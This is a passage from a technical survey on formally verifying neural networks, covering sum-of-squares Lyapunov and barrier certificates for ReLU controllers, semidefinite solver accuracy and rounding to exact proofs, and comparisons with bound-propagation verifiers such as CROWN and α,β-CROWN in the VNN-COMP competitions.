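V(z) − V(z⁺) = ¾z² − x(x − z).

The last term is a multiple of the ReLU equation, so V falls to a quarter of its value at every step and the system is stable. (Using (4/3)z² instead makes the fall exactly z².)

Safety needs a weaker condition. A barrier certificate is a function B that is negative or zero on the starting states, positive on the unsafe states and unable to rise from the first range into the second. Suppose the system starts with |z| ≤ 1 and is unsafe when |z| ≥ 2. Then B = z² − 2 works, because

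−B(z⁺) = 3/2 + ¼(2 − z²) − x(x − z).

If B(z) ≤ 0, every term on the right is nonnegative and the first is positive, so B(z⁺) < 0. For continuous-time systems, *Formal Safety Verification for Nonlinear Systems with Generative Barrier Certificate* (Ren and Zhao, 2026) instead requires B's rate of change to be less than λB, for some polynomial λ. B is therefore decreasing whenever it equals zero, so it cannot cross zero from below.

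In practice V is unknown, so the solver finds its coefficients together with the multipliers. The problem remains a semidefinite program because the identity is linear in both.

### Lyapunov functions that use the network's own neurons

A stable system may have no polynomial V, even in one dimension. Suppose a different controller overshoots, so that z⁺ = −2z for positive z and z⁺ = −z/4 for negative z. Two steps always halve the state, so the system is stable. But the lowest-degree term of a polynomial V would have to be an even power of z with a positive coefficient, so V(−2z) would exceed V(z) for small positive z.

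The methods of Detailleur and colleagues allow V to depend on the ReLU outputs as well. With x = max(z, 0) and y = max(−z, 0), take V = 8x² + y². If x⁺ is the value of x after one step, the ReLU equations give

V(z) − V(z⁺) = 4x² + ½y² + 7(x⁺ − y/4)² + 28x·x⁺.

The last term is a product of two nonnegative outputs, and the rest are squares. The certificate therefore needs that product as an extra constraint, and the program needs the controller's neurons at two consecutive steps. Smooth systems can have the same problem. *Safe and Stable Neural Network Dynamical Systems for Robot Motion Planning* (2025) notes that some stable polynomial systems have no polynomial Lyapunov function.

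### Local stability and an experiment

Many real systems are stable only near the resting state, because motors have limited power. It is then tempting to require V to decrease only on a chosen region, but this is not enough. Detailleur and colleagues give the example z⁺ = 2z on the region z² ≤ ¼, with V = (z² − 4)²/5. This V is nonnegative, and

V(z) − V(2z) − z² = 3z²(¼ − z²) + 3.05z²,

so it decreases as required. Yet the system is unstable. V has a peak at 0, and the state runs downhill away from it.

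The missing step is to find a level γ > V(0) for which the set {V ≤ γ} lies inside the region. No trajectory can leave such a set, so every trajectory that starts in it converges to rest. The set is therefore part of the region of attraction, which consists of all starting states that converge. In the example, the set for any level above V(0) = 3.2 includes all states with |z| up to about 2.83, which extends far outside the region, so the check correctly fails.

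Detailleur and colleagues also search for the set itself, using a barrier-like condition to ensure that trajectories stay inside it. The unknowns that describe the set are then multiplied by unknown multipliers, so the problem is no longer a semidefinite program. They alternate between fixing the shape of the set and fixing the multipliers, which gives a sequence of semidefinite programs in which the certified set never shrinks.

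They tested this on an unstable system with two state variables:

z₁⁺ = z₁ + 0.1z₂,  z₂⁺ = 1.05z₂ + 0.1a,

where the action a is between −1 and 1. No controller can stabilise it from everywhere, since |z₂| can never fall below 2 once it has reached 2. The controller had two hidden layers of five ReLUs and learned from 62,500 examples to imitate a model predictive controller, which solves an optimisation problem at every step. The researchers then adjusted its output layer to make the origin an exact resting state and added two ReLUs to limit the action.

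The certificates used polynomials of degree 6 (order 3). With two states and 24 ReLU outputs over two steps, the full matrix would have 3,654 rows, so the certificates used only some of the monomials. The algorithm stopped after seven iterations, when the solver reported a problem as infeasible because of its numerical tolerance. The algorithm proved the system locally stable and gave a region of attraction. This region was smaller than the set of states the original controller could handle, but it included some states outside that set.

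*Synthesis and SOS-based Stability Verification of a Neural-Network-Based Controller* (2025) uses the method to certify local stability for a network that balances a two-wheeled inverted pendulum. The network also worked on the physical machine, but the proof covers a mathematical model of the pendulum and applies to the machine only as far as that model is accurate. *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification* (Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues, 2025) improves the search with programs that directly optimise the estimated region of attraction.

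### Letting a model propose the certificate

Searching for a barrier certificate has a similar difficulty, because λ multiplies the unknown B. Ren and Zhao train a language model to propose B for polynomial systems. With B fixed, finding λ and the other multipliers is a semidefinite program. A bad proposal fails this check, so it cannot lead to a false proof. To create training examples, they start from a polynomial B and construct a system in which B never increases along any trajectory. They report that the method is several orders of magnitude faster than traditional numerical searches.

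The certificate can also be a neural network, which avoids choosing a polynomial degree but makes the check harder. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) notes that most methods for checking neural barrier certificates rely on logic-based solvers, whose running time grows exponentially on deep networks. In *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026) train the controller and the Lyapunov function together. They check the result by splitting the state space into small pieces and bounding the second and third derivatives on each. Their proofs allow for bounded disturbances, and their six test systems include a cart-pole and a planar quadrotor.

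## Solving the program and checking that the answer is a proof

A certificate is an exact identity, but a semidefinite solver's output only approximates one, because the solver works with rounded numbers and stops once the remaining errors fall below a tolerance. A verifier therefore needs a good approximate solution, which can be hard to get for deep networks, and a way to turn that solution into a proof.

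### Three families of solver

Interior-point methods give the most accurate solutions but are practical only for small programs. MOSEK is the usual commercial choice, and CSDP, SDPA and Clarabel are free alternatives. In *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations*, Chiu and Zhang (2022) note that an MNIST classifier with only 200 ReLUs needs an order-1 matrix with 986 rows, which they consider close to MOSEK's limit. The work on equilibrium networks put that limit at about 5,000 rows.

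First-order methods take many cheap steps instead of a few expensive ones. SCS and COSMO are general-purpose examples. Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020), in *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming*, wrote one for verification, called SDP-FO. It relies on the fact that any multipliers with the right signs give a valid order-1 bound. Let z be the vector of 1, the inputs and the ReLU outputs. Subtracting the constraint terms from γ − f leaves a quadratic form zᵀSz, where the matrix S depends on the multipliers. Suppose that no eigenvalue of S is below −δ, for some δ ≥ 0, and that ‖z‖² ≤ R² on K. Then zᵀSz ≥ −δR², so

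f ≤ γ + δR² on K.

SDP-FO lowers a refined version of this bound using gradient steps. Each step needs the eigenvector for the smallest eigenvalue, which the Lanczos algorithm estimates by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix. For a network, one multiplication takes about as much computation as a forward and a backward pass, and the computer never has to store the matrix.

Dathathri and colleagues used SDP-FO on convolutional networks with 10,000 to 20,000 activations. They estimate that an interior-point method would need about 10 petabytes of memory for 10,000 activations. The smaller order-1 formulation, with one equation per constraint, would need about 13 GB for its linear system, although every step would still factorise matrices with 10,000 rows. SDP-FO took up to three hours per convolutional instance on a GPU. Its bounds were only slightly worse than MOSEK's on small networks,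 but became loose on larger ones. For one CIFAR-10 network with 20,000 activations, it certified 32.8% of the test images, while an attack failed on 64.0%.

Low-rank methods write the moment matrix as UUᵀ, where U has only a few columns, as the two-column method does for the doubly nonnegative relaxation. For a network with 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 100 ReLUs each, the moment matrix has about 486,000 distinct entries, while a ten-column U has 9,850. As with the two-column method, U alone does not prove an upper bound on f.

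Chiu and Zhang therefore take the multipliers that the solver returns, set any with the wrong sign to zero, and compute γ + δR². If δ is too large, they add a column to U and use the eigenvector for the smallest eigenvalue of S to find a better solution. They never needed more than ten columns to bring the gap down to 10⁻⁸. On an adversarially trained network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, the method certified 757 of 1,000 images for changes of Euclidean length 1, while an attack failed on 774. Certification took about 28 seconds per image on a laptop.

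Newer low-rank solvers run on GPUs. *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions* (2025) reports that cuLoRADS solved certain programs with 170 million rows within minutes. A dense matrix of that size would fill over 200 petabytes, so this result is a poor guide to how the solver would perform on networks with fully connected layers. In *A User Manual for cuHALLaR*, Aguirre, Cifuentes and colleagues (2025) provide a Julia interface to a similar solver.

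### Strict feasibility

An interior-point solver keeps its matrices positive definite, meaning that all their eigenvalues are above zero, as it approaches the optimum. A program is strictly feasible if it has a solution with positive definite matrices and slack in every inequality. When the moment program and the certificate program are both strictly feasible, both reach their optimal values, and these values are equal. The solver stops when the values it has computed for the two programs nearly agree.

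Without strict feasibility, the optimal values may differ, or the certificate program may approach its best bound only as its multipliers grow without limit. The second problem occurred at order 2 for the network that applies a ReLU twice. Small rounding errors can then cause large errors in the computed bound.

At order 2, the ReLU equations alone rule out strict feasibility. The square of x² − xv is a multiple of the ReLU equation, so its average must be zero, which gives the moment matrix a zero eigenvalue. Replacing x² with xv throughout removes the redundant row and this zero eigenvalue. At order 1, each ReLU equation only makes two entries of the matrix equal, which does not force a zero eigenvalue, and the main threat to strict feasibility is the network's depth.

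### How the interior shrinks with depth

In June 2025, Ueda and colleagues tested the order-1 relaxation on networks with 20 neurons per layer. They built 50 instances at each depth for each of two image datasets, with images reduced to 5 × 5 pixels. For each instance, they searched for the feasible moment matrix with the largest minimum eigenvalue. If that eigenvalue is zero, the relaxation is not strictly feasible. They used SDPA-GMP, a high-precision version of SDPA, with 512 bits of precision, or about 154 decimal digits.

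The second and third columns of the table show these tests for MNIST. The other columns show the share of verification programs that ordinary SDPA finished in a separate experiment with full-size images.

| Layers | Feasibility tests solved | Average best smallest eigenvalue | Programs solved, 2018 relaxation | Programs solved, ReLU equations loosened | Programs solved, hidden bounds removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
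| 2 | 98% | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 98% | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 6 | 98% | 8 × 10⁻⁸ | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 8 | 98% | 4 × 10⁻⁹ | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 18% | Below solver error | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| 12 | 2% | Below solver error | 0% | 78% | 100% |
| 16 | 0% | Below solver error | 0% | 24% | 66% |

From 10 layers on, the computed eigenvalues were slightly negative. This must be numerical error, because any real input gives a feasible matrix with no negative eigenvalue. The tests therefore can't show whether the interior has vanished or is just tiny. When the ReLU equations were removed, which can only enlarge the interior, the average eigenvalue stayed positive but fell from 4 × 10⁻⁹ at 8 layers to 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ at 16. This suggests that the interior shrinks steadily with depth rather than vanishing suddenly, though either would affect a solver in much the same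 way.

Ueda and colleagues also used ordinary SDPA to test one instance on each of four benchmark networks with 100 neurons per layer. The results ranged from −1.8 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.1 × 10⁻⁴. They are weak evidence because the solver's error was as large as the values.

One of the two causes they give is neurons that are always inactive. If the upper bound on such a neuron's output x is zero, the bound constraint forces L(x²) to be zero. A positive semidefinite matrix with a zero on its diagonal has a zero eigenvalue, so the feasible set has no interior. Preprocessing removes the inactive neurons it can find, but Ueda and colleagues argue that any it misses still cause the problem.

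But the argument needs the bound in the program to be exactly zero, and a missed neuron has a positive bound, so a missed inactive neuron does not always remove the interior. For example, suppose v lies between −3 and −1 and the program contains only the loose bound x ≤ 1. The pseudo-moments L(v) = −2, L(v²) = 4.8, L(x) = 0.05 and L(x²) = L(xv) = 0.04 give a positive definite matrix and leave slack in every inequality.

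The other cause is small weights. In the vector picture of order 1, a neuron's output vector is never longer than its pre-activation vector. This gives

L(x²) ≤ (1 + T)·‖w‖²,

where w contains the neuron's weights and bias, and T bounds the sum of L(x²) over the previous layer. The smallest eigenvalue can't exceed any diagonal entry, so a single neuron with ‖w‖ = 0.001 and T = 99 limits it to 10⁻⁴. A deeper network has more neurons and so more chances to contain one like this. The inequality does not fully explain the effect of depth, however, because T can grow from layer to layer.

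### Five remedies, and the harm that bounds can do

Ueda and colleagues tried five remedies:

- letting each ReLU equation fail by up to 0.01 on average;
- enlarging the ReLU's graph to include a leaky ReLU;
- rescaling the rows and columns of the matrix;
- rescaling the weights of each layer;
- removing the bounds on hidden neurons.

Only the first and last helped much. At 10 layers, the other three solved at most 8% of the programs.

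Existing methods could not solve 41% of the programs, and the remedies solved 88% of those. Removing the hidden bounds is enough to reach 88%, as the success rates in the table show. Removing them barely changed the certified bound, whereas loosening the ReLU equations weakened it noticeably. Ueda and colleagues conclude that verifiers inherited the hidden bounds from linear programming, where the triangle relaxation needs them, and that they can do harm in a semidefinite program.

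This conflicts with the experiments by Raghunathan and colleagues, in which the order-1 relaxation without bounds on the hidden units failed on more than 90% of images. The comparison by Ueda and colleagues covers only narrow networks, and only instances that every method solved, so it can't show how much the bounds help on wider networks. A sensible approach is to keep the bounds at first and remove them if the solver fails. Removing constraints can only enlarge the feasible set of the relaxation, so the result remains valid.

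### Why "optimal" is not yet a proof

A solver reports "optimal" when its errors are below its tolerances. The two sides of the certificate's identity may still differ by a small polynomial, called the residual, and the Gram matrices may have slightly negative eigenvalues. Ueda and colleagues found a case in which MOSEK's solution violated the equations by about 10⁻⁶, and note that one of the solver's settings permits negative eigenvalues.

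The errors can be much larger than one would expect from the tolerances. Kočvara (2026), in *Failure Modes of Interior-Point SDP Solvers on Moment–SOS Hierarchies*, tested solvers on problems with known or conjectured bounds, including the earlier example of maximising v² subject to (1 − v²)³ ≥ 0, where no finite order gives the true maximum. At order 11 the exact bound is 1 + 1/99, about 1.0101.

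| Solver | Computed bound | Reported status |
|---|---|---|
| DSDP | 1.0101 | Optimal |
| Hypatia | 1.0128 | Optimal |
| COSMO | 1.0469 | Optimal |
| SCS | 1.0609 | Optimal |
| MOSEK | 1.0153 | Slow progress |
| Clarabel | 1.0191 | Almost optimal |

Clarabel's values for the moment program and the certificate program agreed to every printed digit, although both values were wrong. A small gap between the two therefore does not show that either is accurate.

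The wrong bounds in this table are too high, which is safe. A bound that is too low can produce a false proof. The maximum of f = −(1 − x²)(1 − y²) on the square is 0, but one of CSDP's values at order 30 corresponds to an upper bound of −1.8 × 10⁻⁷. A verifier that relied on this number would accept the false claim that f is negative everywhere on the square.

Plotting the bounds against the order does not reliably reveal the problem. On the v² example, CSDP's error fell smoothly as the order ω rose, but roughly in proportion to 1/ω instead of the correct 1/ω². Loraine, a solver with about four times the usual precision, matched the exact formula.

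Low precision also affects the rank test for finding a worst-case input. In another of Kočvara's examples, the moment matrix appeared to have rank 18 at a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ but rank 6 at 10⁻¹⁶. All these examples have one or two variables, and most of the failures occur at high orders, so they do not show how often solvers fail on order-1 programs for networks.

### Adding the error to the bound

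One repair is to measure the errors and raise the bound to cover them. Take a single neuron with v between −1 and 1, for which x ≤ 1 has an exact order-1 certificate. Suppose a solver returns γ = 1, the multiplier 0.501 for 1 − v² and −1 for the ReLU equation, and a Gram matrix Q with rows

(0.500, 0, −0.500)
(0, 0.498, −0.500)
(−0.500, −0.500, 0.999).

With z = (1, v, x), expanding everything gives

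1 − x = zᵀQz + 0.501(1 − v²) − x(x − v) + (−0.001 + 0.003v² + 0.001x²).

The last bracket is the residual, which is never below −0.001. In larger problems, a computer can bound the residual by multiplying the absolute value of each coefficient by the largest absolute value of its monomial on K, then adding the results.

The matrix Q also has an eigenvalue slightly below −0.001. To bound it rigorously, add 0.0011 to each diagonal entry and apply Gaussian elimination. The pivots are 0.5011, 0.4991 and about 0.0003. They are all positive, so no eigenvalue of Q is below −0.0011. Interval arithmetic shows that x ≤ 1, so ‖z‖² = 1 + v² + x² is at most 3 and zᵀQz ≥ −0.0033. Together with the residual, this proves

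x ≤ 1 + 0.0033 + 0.001 = 1.0043.

At order 1 we can do better by discarding the solver's Gram matrix and keeping only its multipliers. Subtracting the constraint terms from 1 − x leaves a quadratic form whose matrix has rows

(0.499, 0, −0.5)
(0, 0.501, −0.5)
(−0.5, −0.5, 1).

There is no residual, and the smallest eigenvalue is about −1.3 × 10⁻⁶, so x ≤ 1.000005. The bound γ + δR² comes from this calculation. At order 2 and above, the multipliers do not determine a unique Gram matrix, so the residual usually has to be bounded separately.

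This repair loosens the bound more when the variables can take larger values. With 1,000 variables between −1 and 1, an eigenvalue of −10⁻⁶ adds about 0.001 to the bound. If the variables can be as large as 100, it adds about 10, which makes the bound useless. Good bounds on hidden neurons are therefore worth computing for this check, even if the program leaves them out.

Dathathri and colleagues estimate eigenvalues with the Lanczos method during the search, which takes 0.2 seconds per step on a large convolutional network. For the final bound they run a full eigenvalue decomposition, which takes five minutes. The decomposition still uses floating-point numbers, so a strict proof must also allow for its rounding error. *Exact certification for conic optimization over quadratic modules* (2026) notes that verified tests of positive definiteness can do this without constructing large matrices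 of fractions.

### Rounding to an exact certificate

The other repair produces an exact identity. For the single neuron, we can keep the multipliers 0.501 and −1 and raise γ to 1.00001. The top-left entry of the last matrix becomes 0.49901 and the matrix is positive definite. Every number is a finite decimal, so this is an exact certificate for x ≤ 1.00001.

At higher orders, the usual method, due to Peyrl and Parrilo, rounds the Gram matrices to fractions, computes the residual exactly, and then makes the smallest change to the matrices that removes the residual. In Parrilo's quartic example, three entries of the Gram matrix contribute to the coefficient of x²y². If that coefficient is 0.003 too large, the method subtracts 0.001 from each of them. Finally, it checks in exact arithmetic that the corrected matrices are positive semidefinite. *Certified bounds on optimization problems in quantum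 theory* (2025) extends the method to problems with constraints and sparse or symmetric data.

The final check can fail when a Gram matrix has a zero eigenvalue, because even a tiny correction can make that eigenvalue negative. Exact bounds often lead to this situation. If s₀ is zero at a maximiser, for instance, its Gram matrix has a zero eigenvalue there. Recent work avoids the difficulty in several ways:

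- *Almost tight spherical 2e-designs* (2026) requires the matrices to be positive definite by a small margin, which leaves room for the correction. Clarabel was accurate enough for most of its certificates, and SDPA-GMP solved the rest.
- *A New Upper Bound for the Turán Density of the Tetrahedron* (2026) writes each matrix as a sum of squares of vectors and rounds the vectors. The rounded matrix is then automatically positive semidefinite, and all the error goes into the bound. Finer rounding reduced the loss from 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ to 8.7 × 10⁻⁸.
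- *From LLM-Generated Conjectures to Lean Formalizations* (2026) first refines the numerical solution, and recovers exact vectors when correcting the whole matrix would fail.

For verification, adding a small margin to γ is usually the simplest choice, since the claim only requires γ < 0. If the computed bound is −0.2, raising γ to −0.19 still leaves it negative. If the bound is −10⁻⁷, the network may be safe, but proving it requires a much more accurate solution.

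### Proof assistants

A proof assistant, such as the widely used Lean, is a program that checks every step of a formal proof. *A Proof of the Dittert Conjecture in Dimension 4* (2026) gives Lean an exact sum-of-squares certificate with constraints. Lean expands the certificate using fractions, confirms that it equals the target polynomial, and derives the theorem from it, so nobody has to trust the solver that found the certificate.

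Other tools automate every step from a numerical solution to a Lean proof. *From LLM-Generated Conjectures to Lean Formalizations* does this for polynomial inequalities. *IneqAgent* (2026) searches for certificates of Putinar's form. It first finds exact versions of the squares that multiply the inequalities, then keeps them fixed while it recovers the rest of the certificate. These projects prove mathematical inequalities rather than properties of networks, but the certificates have the same form. A network certificate would be much larger, and exact fractions tend to grow longer during elimination, so the check could be slow.

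Even a formally checked identity proves a result only about the constraints encoded in the generators. If someone copies a weight incorrectly or reverses an inequality, Lean will still accept the proof, but the proof will be about the wrong network. The encoding also treats the network as a function of real numbers, while the deployed network rounds at every layer, so the margin has to cover that rounding as well.

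### A checklist of failures

The most dangerous mistake is a wrong generator that excludes real inputs, because the certificate can then pass its checks even though the claim is false. A simple test is to run the network on random inputs and substitute the resulting values into every generator. Every constraint should hold to within rounding error, and no value of f should exceed the bound.

Software defaults can also affect the result. According to JuMP's *Certificate*, which documents the package SumOfSquares.jl, the default degree is the highest already present in the claim and the constraints. For a ReLU encoding this means order 1. The package can use the equations to simplify the claim before it chooses the squares. This makes the program smaller, but the lower degree may not be enough for a certificate.

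| Problem | Symptom | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| An input has no bound, or only linear bounds at order 1 | The certificate program is infeasible, or the moment program is unbounded | Write each interval as a quadratic inequality |
| Hidden neurons have no bounds | The solver finishes, but the bound is very loose | Add quadratic bounds from interval arithmetic or CROWN |
| The relaxation has almost no interior | The solver stalls on deep networks but works on shallow ones | Remove decided neurons, then remove hidden bounds |
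| Poor scaling | The bound changes with the solver or its precision, or the repair adds a large error | Rescale variables to lie between −1 and 1, or use higher precision |
| A generator excludes real inputs | The network reaches a value above the "proved" bound | Test every generator on random inputs |
| A generator is missing | The bound stays loose at every order, and the suggested worst case breaks a ReLU rule | Compare the program with the full encoding |
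| The order is too low | The solver finishes cleanly, but the bound stays well above anything an attack finds | Add redundant constraints, split the input set, or use order 2 on some variables |

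## How large a network can be certified, and when another method is better

Verifiers that use linear bounds and case splitting, rather than sums of squares, have certified properties of a network with 138 million parameters. Semidefinite methods are limited to much smaller networks, but they can give far tighter bounds when the allowed input changes form a Euclidean ball. The best method therefore depends on the input set and the kind of property being certified, as well as on network size.

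### Bound propagation, branching and integer programming

CROWN and its successors work backwards from the specification. Suppose f is a weighted sum of ReLU outputs. If an undecided neuron's output x has a positive weight, CROWN replaces x with the upper edge of its triangle. If the weight is negative, it uses a line αv below the ReLU's graph, with α between 0 and 1. This gives an affine function of the pre-activations, and so of the previous layer's outputs. Repeating the step down to the inputs gives

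f(u) ≤ g·u + k for every allowed u.

The largest value of g·u + k over a box has a simple formula. The result is a certificate without squares, because it only combines linear inequalities using nonnegative constants. The computation is mostly matrix multiplication, which GPUs do quickly.

For the two-neuron network, with x₁ = max(u₁ + u₂, 0) and x₂ = max(u₁ − u₂, 0), this gives the triangle relaxation's bound of 3, although the true maximum is 2. Branch-and-bound improves the bound by splitting on the sign of one pre-activation at a time and bounding each case. If v₁ ≤ 0, then x₁ = 0 and the triangle bound on x₂ gives 2, so this case needs no further split. If v₁ ≥ 0, the bound is still 3, so this case must be split again on the sign of v₂. Branch-and-bound therefore proves the exact bound with three cases, whereas listing every combination of signs takes four.

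Mixed-integer programming gives each undecided neuron a variable d that must be 0 or 1. If v lies between l < 0 and h > 0, the constraints are

x ≥ 0,  x ≥ v,  x ≤ hd,  x ≤ v − l(1 − d).

Setting d = 1 forces x = v, and d = 0 forces x = 0. If d may take any value from 0 to 1, the constraints describe the triangle relaxation. The solver computes bounds from this relaxation and then branches on d.

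The verifier α,β-CROWN combines these methods. It adjusts the slopes α by gradient steps, adds the sign conditions from branching to the linear bounds, and uses mixed-integer programming on smaller networks.

### The limit on single-neuron relaxations

The triangle is the smallest convex set that contains an undecided ReLU's graph, so any method that encloses each neuron's pair (v, x) in its own convex set allows every point that the triangles allow. Given the same pre-activation ranges, such a method cannot give a better bound than linear programming over the triangles. On the two-neuron network, no choice of slopes can bring the bound below 3. Salman and co-authors described this limit in 2019, and later papers call it the convex relaxation barrier.

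*SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the limit can matter. One experiment used 200 MNIST images and allowed each to change by a Euclidean distance of up to 1. The linear program over triangles used the exact ball of inputs and the tightest pre-activation ranges that linear programming can find, and it certified 9% of the images. An order-1 semidefinite relaxation with the same inputs and ranges certified 53%, so the difference comes mainly from how the two programs treat the neurons together. An attack showed that no method could certify more than 54%.

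Several kinds of method can pass the limit:

- Order-1 semidefinite relaxations link neurons through one matrix, which lowers the bound in the two-neuron example to 2.414.
- One-neuron hulls use a neuron's individual inputs instead of only their weighted sum, and give the exact bound of 2.
- Multi-neuron linear relaxations add inequalities that involve several outputs, such as x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2.
- Branching and mixed-integer programming consider the signs of the neurons case by case.

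It is hard to decide which neurons to combine in a multi-neuron relaxation, because a layer of 500 neurons has 124,750 pairs and about 20.7 million triples. In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) generate multi-neuron inequalities for only a few neurons, which they choose using the scores that branching methods use to pick the next neuron to split. Adding this method to the verifier Marabou let it solve 49% more queries on fully connected MNIST networks and reduced the running time by 17%. They compared it with other methods in Marabou, so the result does not show how it would perform against α,β-CROWN.

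### What the competitions show

No semidefinite or sum-of-squares tool was among the seven tools ranked in the neural network verification competition VNN-COMP in 2025, or the thirteen ranked in 2026. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) concluded in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the best tools were converging on GPU bound propagation with branch-and-bound. The same approach won in 2026, when α,β-CROWN came first again and solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track. Vibecheck, which the coding agent Claude Code wrote over two months, came second with 3,108.

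The table gives some of α,β-CROWN's results from *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

| Benchmark | Network | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 300 ReLUs, 5 inputs | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Stability of a quadrotor controller | 275 parameters, 6 inputs | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5–3.8 million parameters | 127 | 33 | 40 |
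| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 parameters | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Binary traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million parameters | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million parameters | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. Some VGG16 instances allow only a single pixel to change, while the transformers are small but have more complicated nonlinear operations. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances. The benchmark's designers had removed most instances with known counterexamples, which weakens this evidence because a false proof would be hard to detect.

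Branching accounts for much of the progress on hard instances. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, ran an attack, then CROWN and α-CROWN, and did not branch. On a malware benchmark it proved 120 properties, one fewer than α,β-CROWN. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark, whose designers had filtered out the instances that plain CROWN could prove, it proved none, while α,β-CROWN proved 127. SuperSimple ran without a GPU, which may explain part of the difference.

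The absence of semidefinite methods from the competition is weaker evidence against them than it seems. Most of the competition's input sets are boxes, and many instances have time limits of about 100 seconds, far less than the first order-1 relaxation needed per image. The competing teams also vote on which benchmarks enter the main track, which may favour problems their tools can handle.

### SDP-CROWN and Euclidean changes

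CROWN handles a Euclidean ball poorly because it builds its linear bounds over a box that contains the ball. With n inputs, the corners of the smallest such box are √n times as far from the centre as the adversary can go.

SDP-CROWN keeps the slopes of CROWN's affine bound but uses a semidefinite relaxation to compute a smaller constant term. Consider n neurons with xᵢ = max(uᵢ, 0), inputs in the unit ball around the origin and the specification x₁ + … + xₙ. Its true maximum is √n. CROWN uses xᵢ ≤ (uᵢ + 1)/2 for each neuron, which gives

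Σxᵢ ≤ ½Σuᵢ + n/2.

SDP-CROWN proves the same inequality with √n/2 in place of n/2. Since Σuᵢ is at most √n on the ball, SDP-CROWN's bound on the sum is exactly √n. For 100 neurons this bound is 10, while CROWN's is 55.

The improved inequality has an order-1 certificate:

½Σuᵢ + √n/2 − Σxᵢ = (√n/4)Σ(2xᵢ − uᵢ − 1/√n)² + (√n/4)(1 − Σuᵢ²) − √n Σxᵢ(xᵢ − uᵢ).

Because (2xᵢ − uᵢ)² = uᵢ² + 4xᵢ(xᵢ − uᵢ), the quadratic terms on the right cancel and leave the left side. Each square contains the variables of only one neuron, so the verifier does not need a large matrix. The neurons are linked through the ball constraint, which has a single multiplier.

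The general formula covers a ball of radius ρ around any centre ū. For output weights a, any slopes g and any λ > 0,

Σaᵢxᵢ ≤ Σgᵢuᵢ + ½λ(ρ² − ‖ū‖²) + (1/(2λ))Σφᵢ²,

where φᵢ is the largest of aᵢ − gᵢ + λūᵢ, gᵢ − λūᵢ and 0. The multiplier of the ball constraint is λ/2. In the example, aᵢ = 1, gᵢ = ½ and λ = √n/2.

A deeper network needs one additional parameter λ per layer, which the verifier adjusts by gradient steps along with the slopes. Chiu and colleagues prove that for a single ReLU layer with inputs centred at zero, the constant term can be smaller than CROWN's by a factor of up to √n. For other centres and deeper networks, the evidence for improvement is experimental.

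The next table shows the percentage of 200 images that each method certified in these tests. The "branching or cuts" column gives the best result among β-CROWN, which adds branching, and two extensions that also add linear inequalities, called cuts. The Lipschitz method multiplies the norms of the layers. The last column gives the upper limit on these percentages, found by an attack.

| Network | α-CROWN | Branching or cuts | Lipschitz | SDP-CROWN | Order-1 program | Limit |
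|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 1.5 | 41 | 29 | 32.5 | 53 | 54 |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 0 | 0 | 77 | 79.5 | Too slow | 84 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-C | 24.5 | 36 | 36.5 | 42.5 | Too slow | 47 |
| CIFAR-10, large convolutional | 2.5 | 6 | 47.5 | 63.5 | Too slow | 72.5 |

The last network has about 65,000 neurons and 2.47 million parameters. SDP-CROWN took 73 seconds per image on it, while the methods with branching or cuts took more than 280 seconds. On the smallest network, SDP-CROWN took 2.5 seconds but certified fewer images than cuts did, and far fewer than the order-1 program, which took about 18 minutes per image. SDP-CROWN therefore keeps only part of the semidefinite relaxation's accuracy.

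Chiu and colleagues had retrained all these networks to have small Lipschitz bounds, which helps explain why multiplying the layers' norms beat branching on most of them. The results may not carry over to networks trained in other ways, and they concern only the Euclidean norm. When each pixel can change independently, the input set is already a box, so CROWN loses nothing by enclosing it in one.

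### When sums of squares are worth the cost

There is a strong case for using sums of squares to certify a small network against Euclidean changes to its input. On the MNIST network above, the order-1 program came within one percentage point of the limit set by the attack, while the best method with cuts fell 13 points short. Such a program is also useful for finding a close numerical bound instead of a yes-or-no answer.

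Other methods can be better than sums of squares even on small networks. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 properties of the small aircraft networks exactly, within a limit of 116 seconds per property. α,β-CROWN settled many of them in about two seconds each. In the original experiments, some properties had taken days. When a network has only a few inputs, splitting the input box or the neurons' signs quickly produces easy cases.

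Sums of squares have an advantage in control problems with polynomial dynamics because the solver can search for a Lyapunov function and its proof together. In the competition's quadrotor benchmark, the designers had already trained the controller and the Lyapunov function, and the tools only had to check them. The designers had also replaced the quadrotor's dynamics with a small ReLU network, so the proofs apply to that approximation. But bound propagation can handle nonlinear functions other than ReLU. On a power-grid benchmark with quadratic and trigonometric functions, α,β-CROWN solved 68 of 69 instances.

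Sum-of-squares methods also accept any input region described by polynomial inequalities, but regions with flat sides can be handled with less computation. *Fit-LRP* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) computes an affine bound over a box as usual, then maximises it over the actual region with a few small linear programs. In a spacecraft docking problem, one such bound reached 23.1 at a corner of the box outside the region, but its maximum over the region itself was −0.82, which proved the claim without any splitting. Across the paper's benchmarks, the method reduced the number of branches on the hardest region by a factor of 47.

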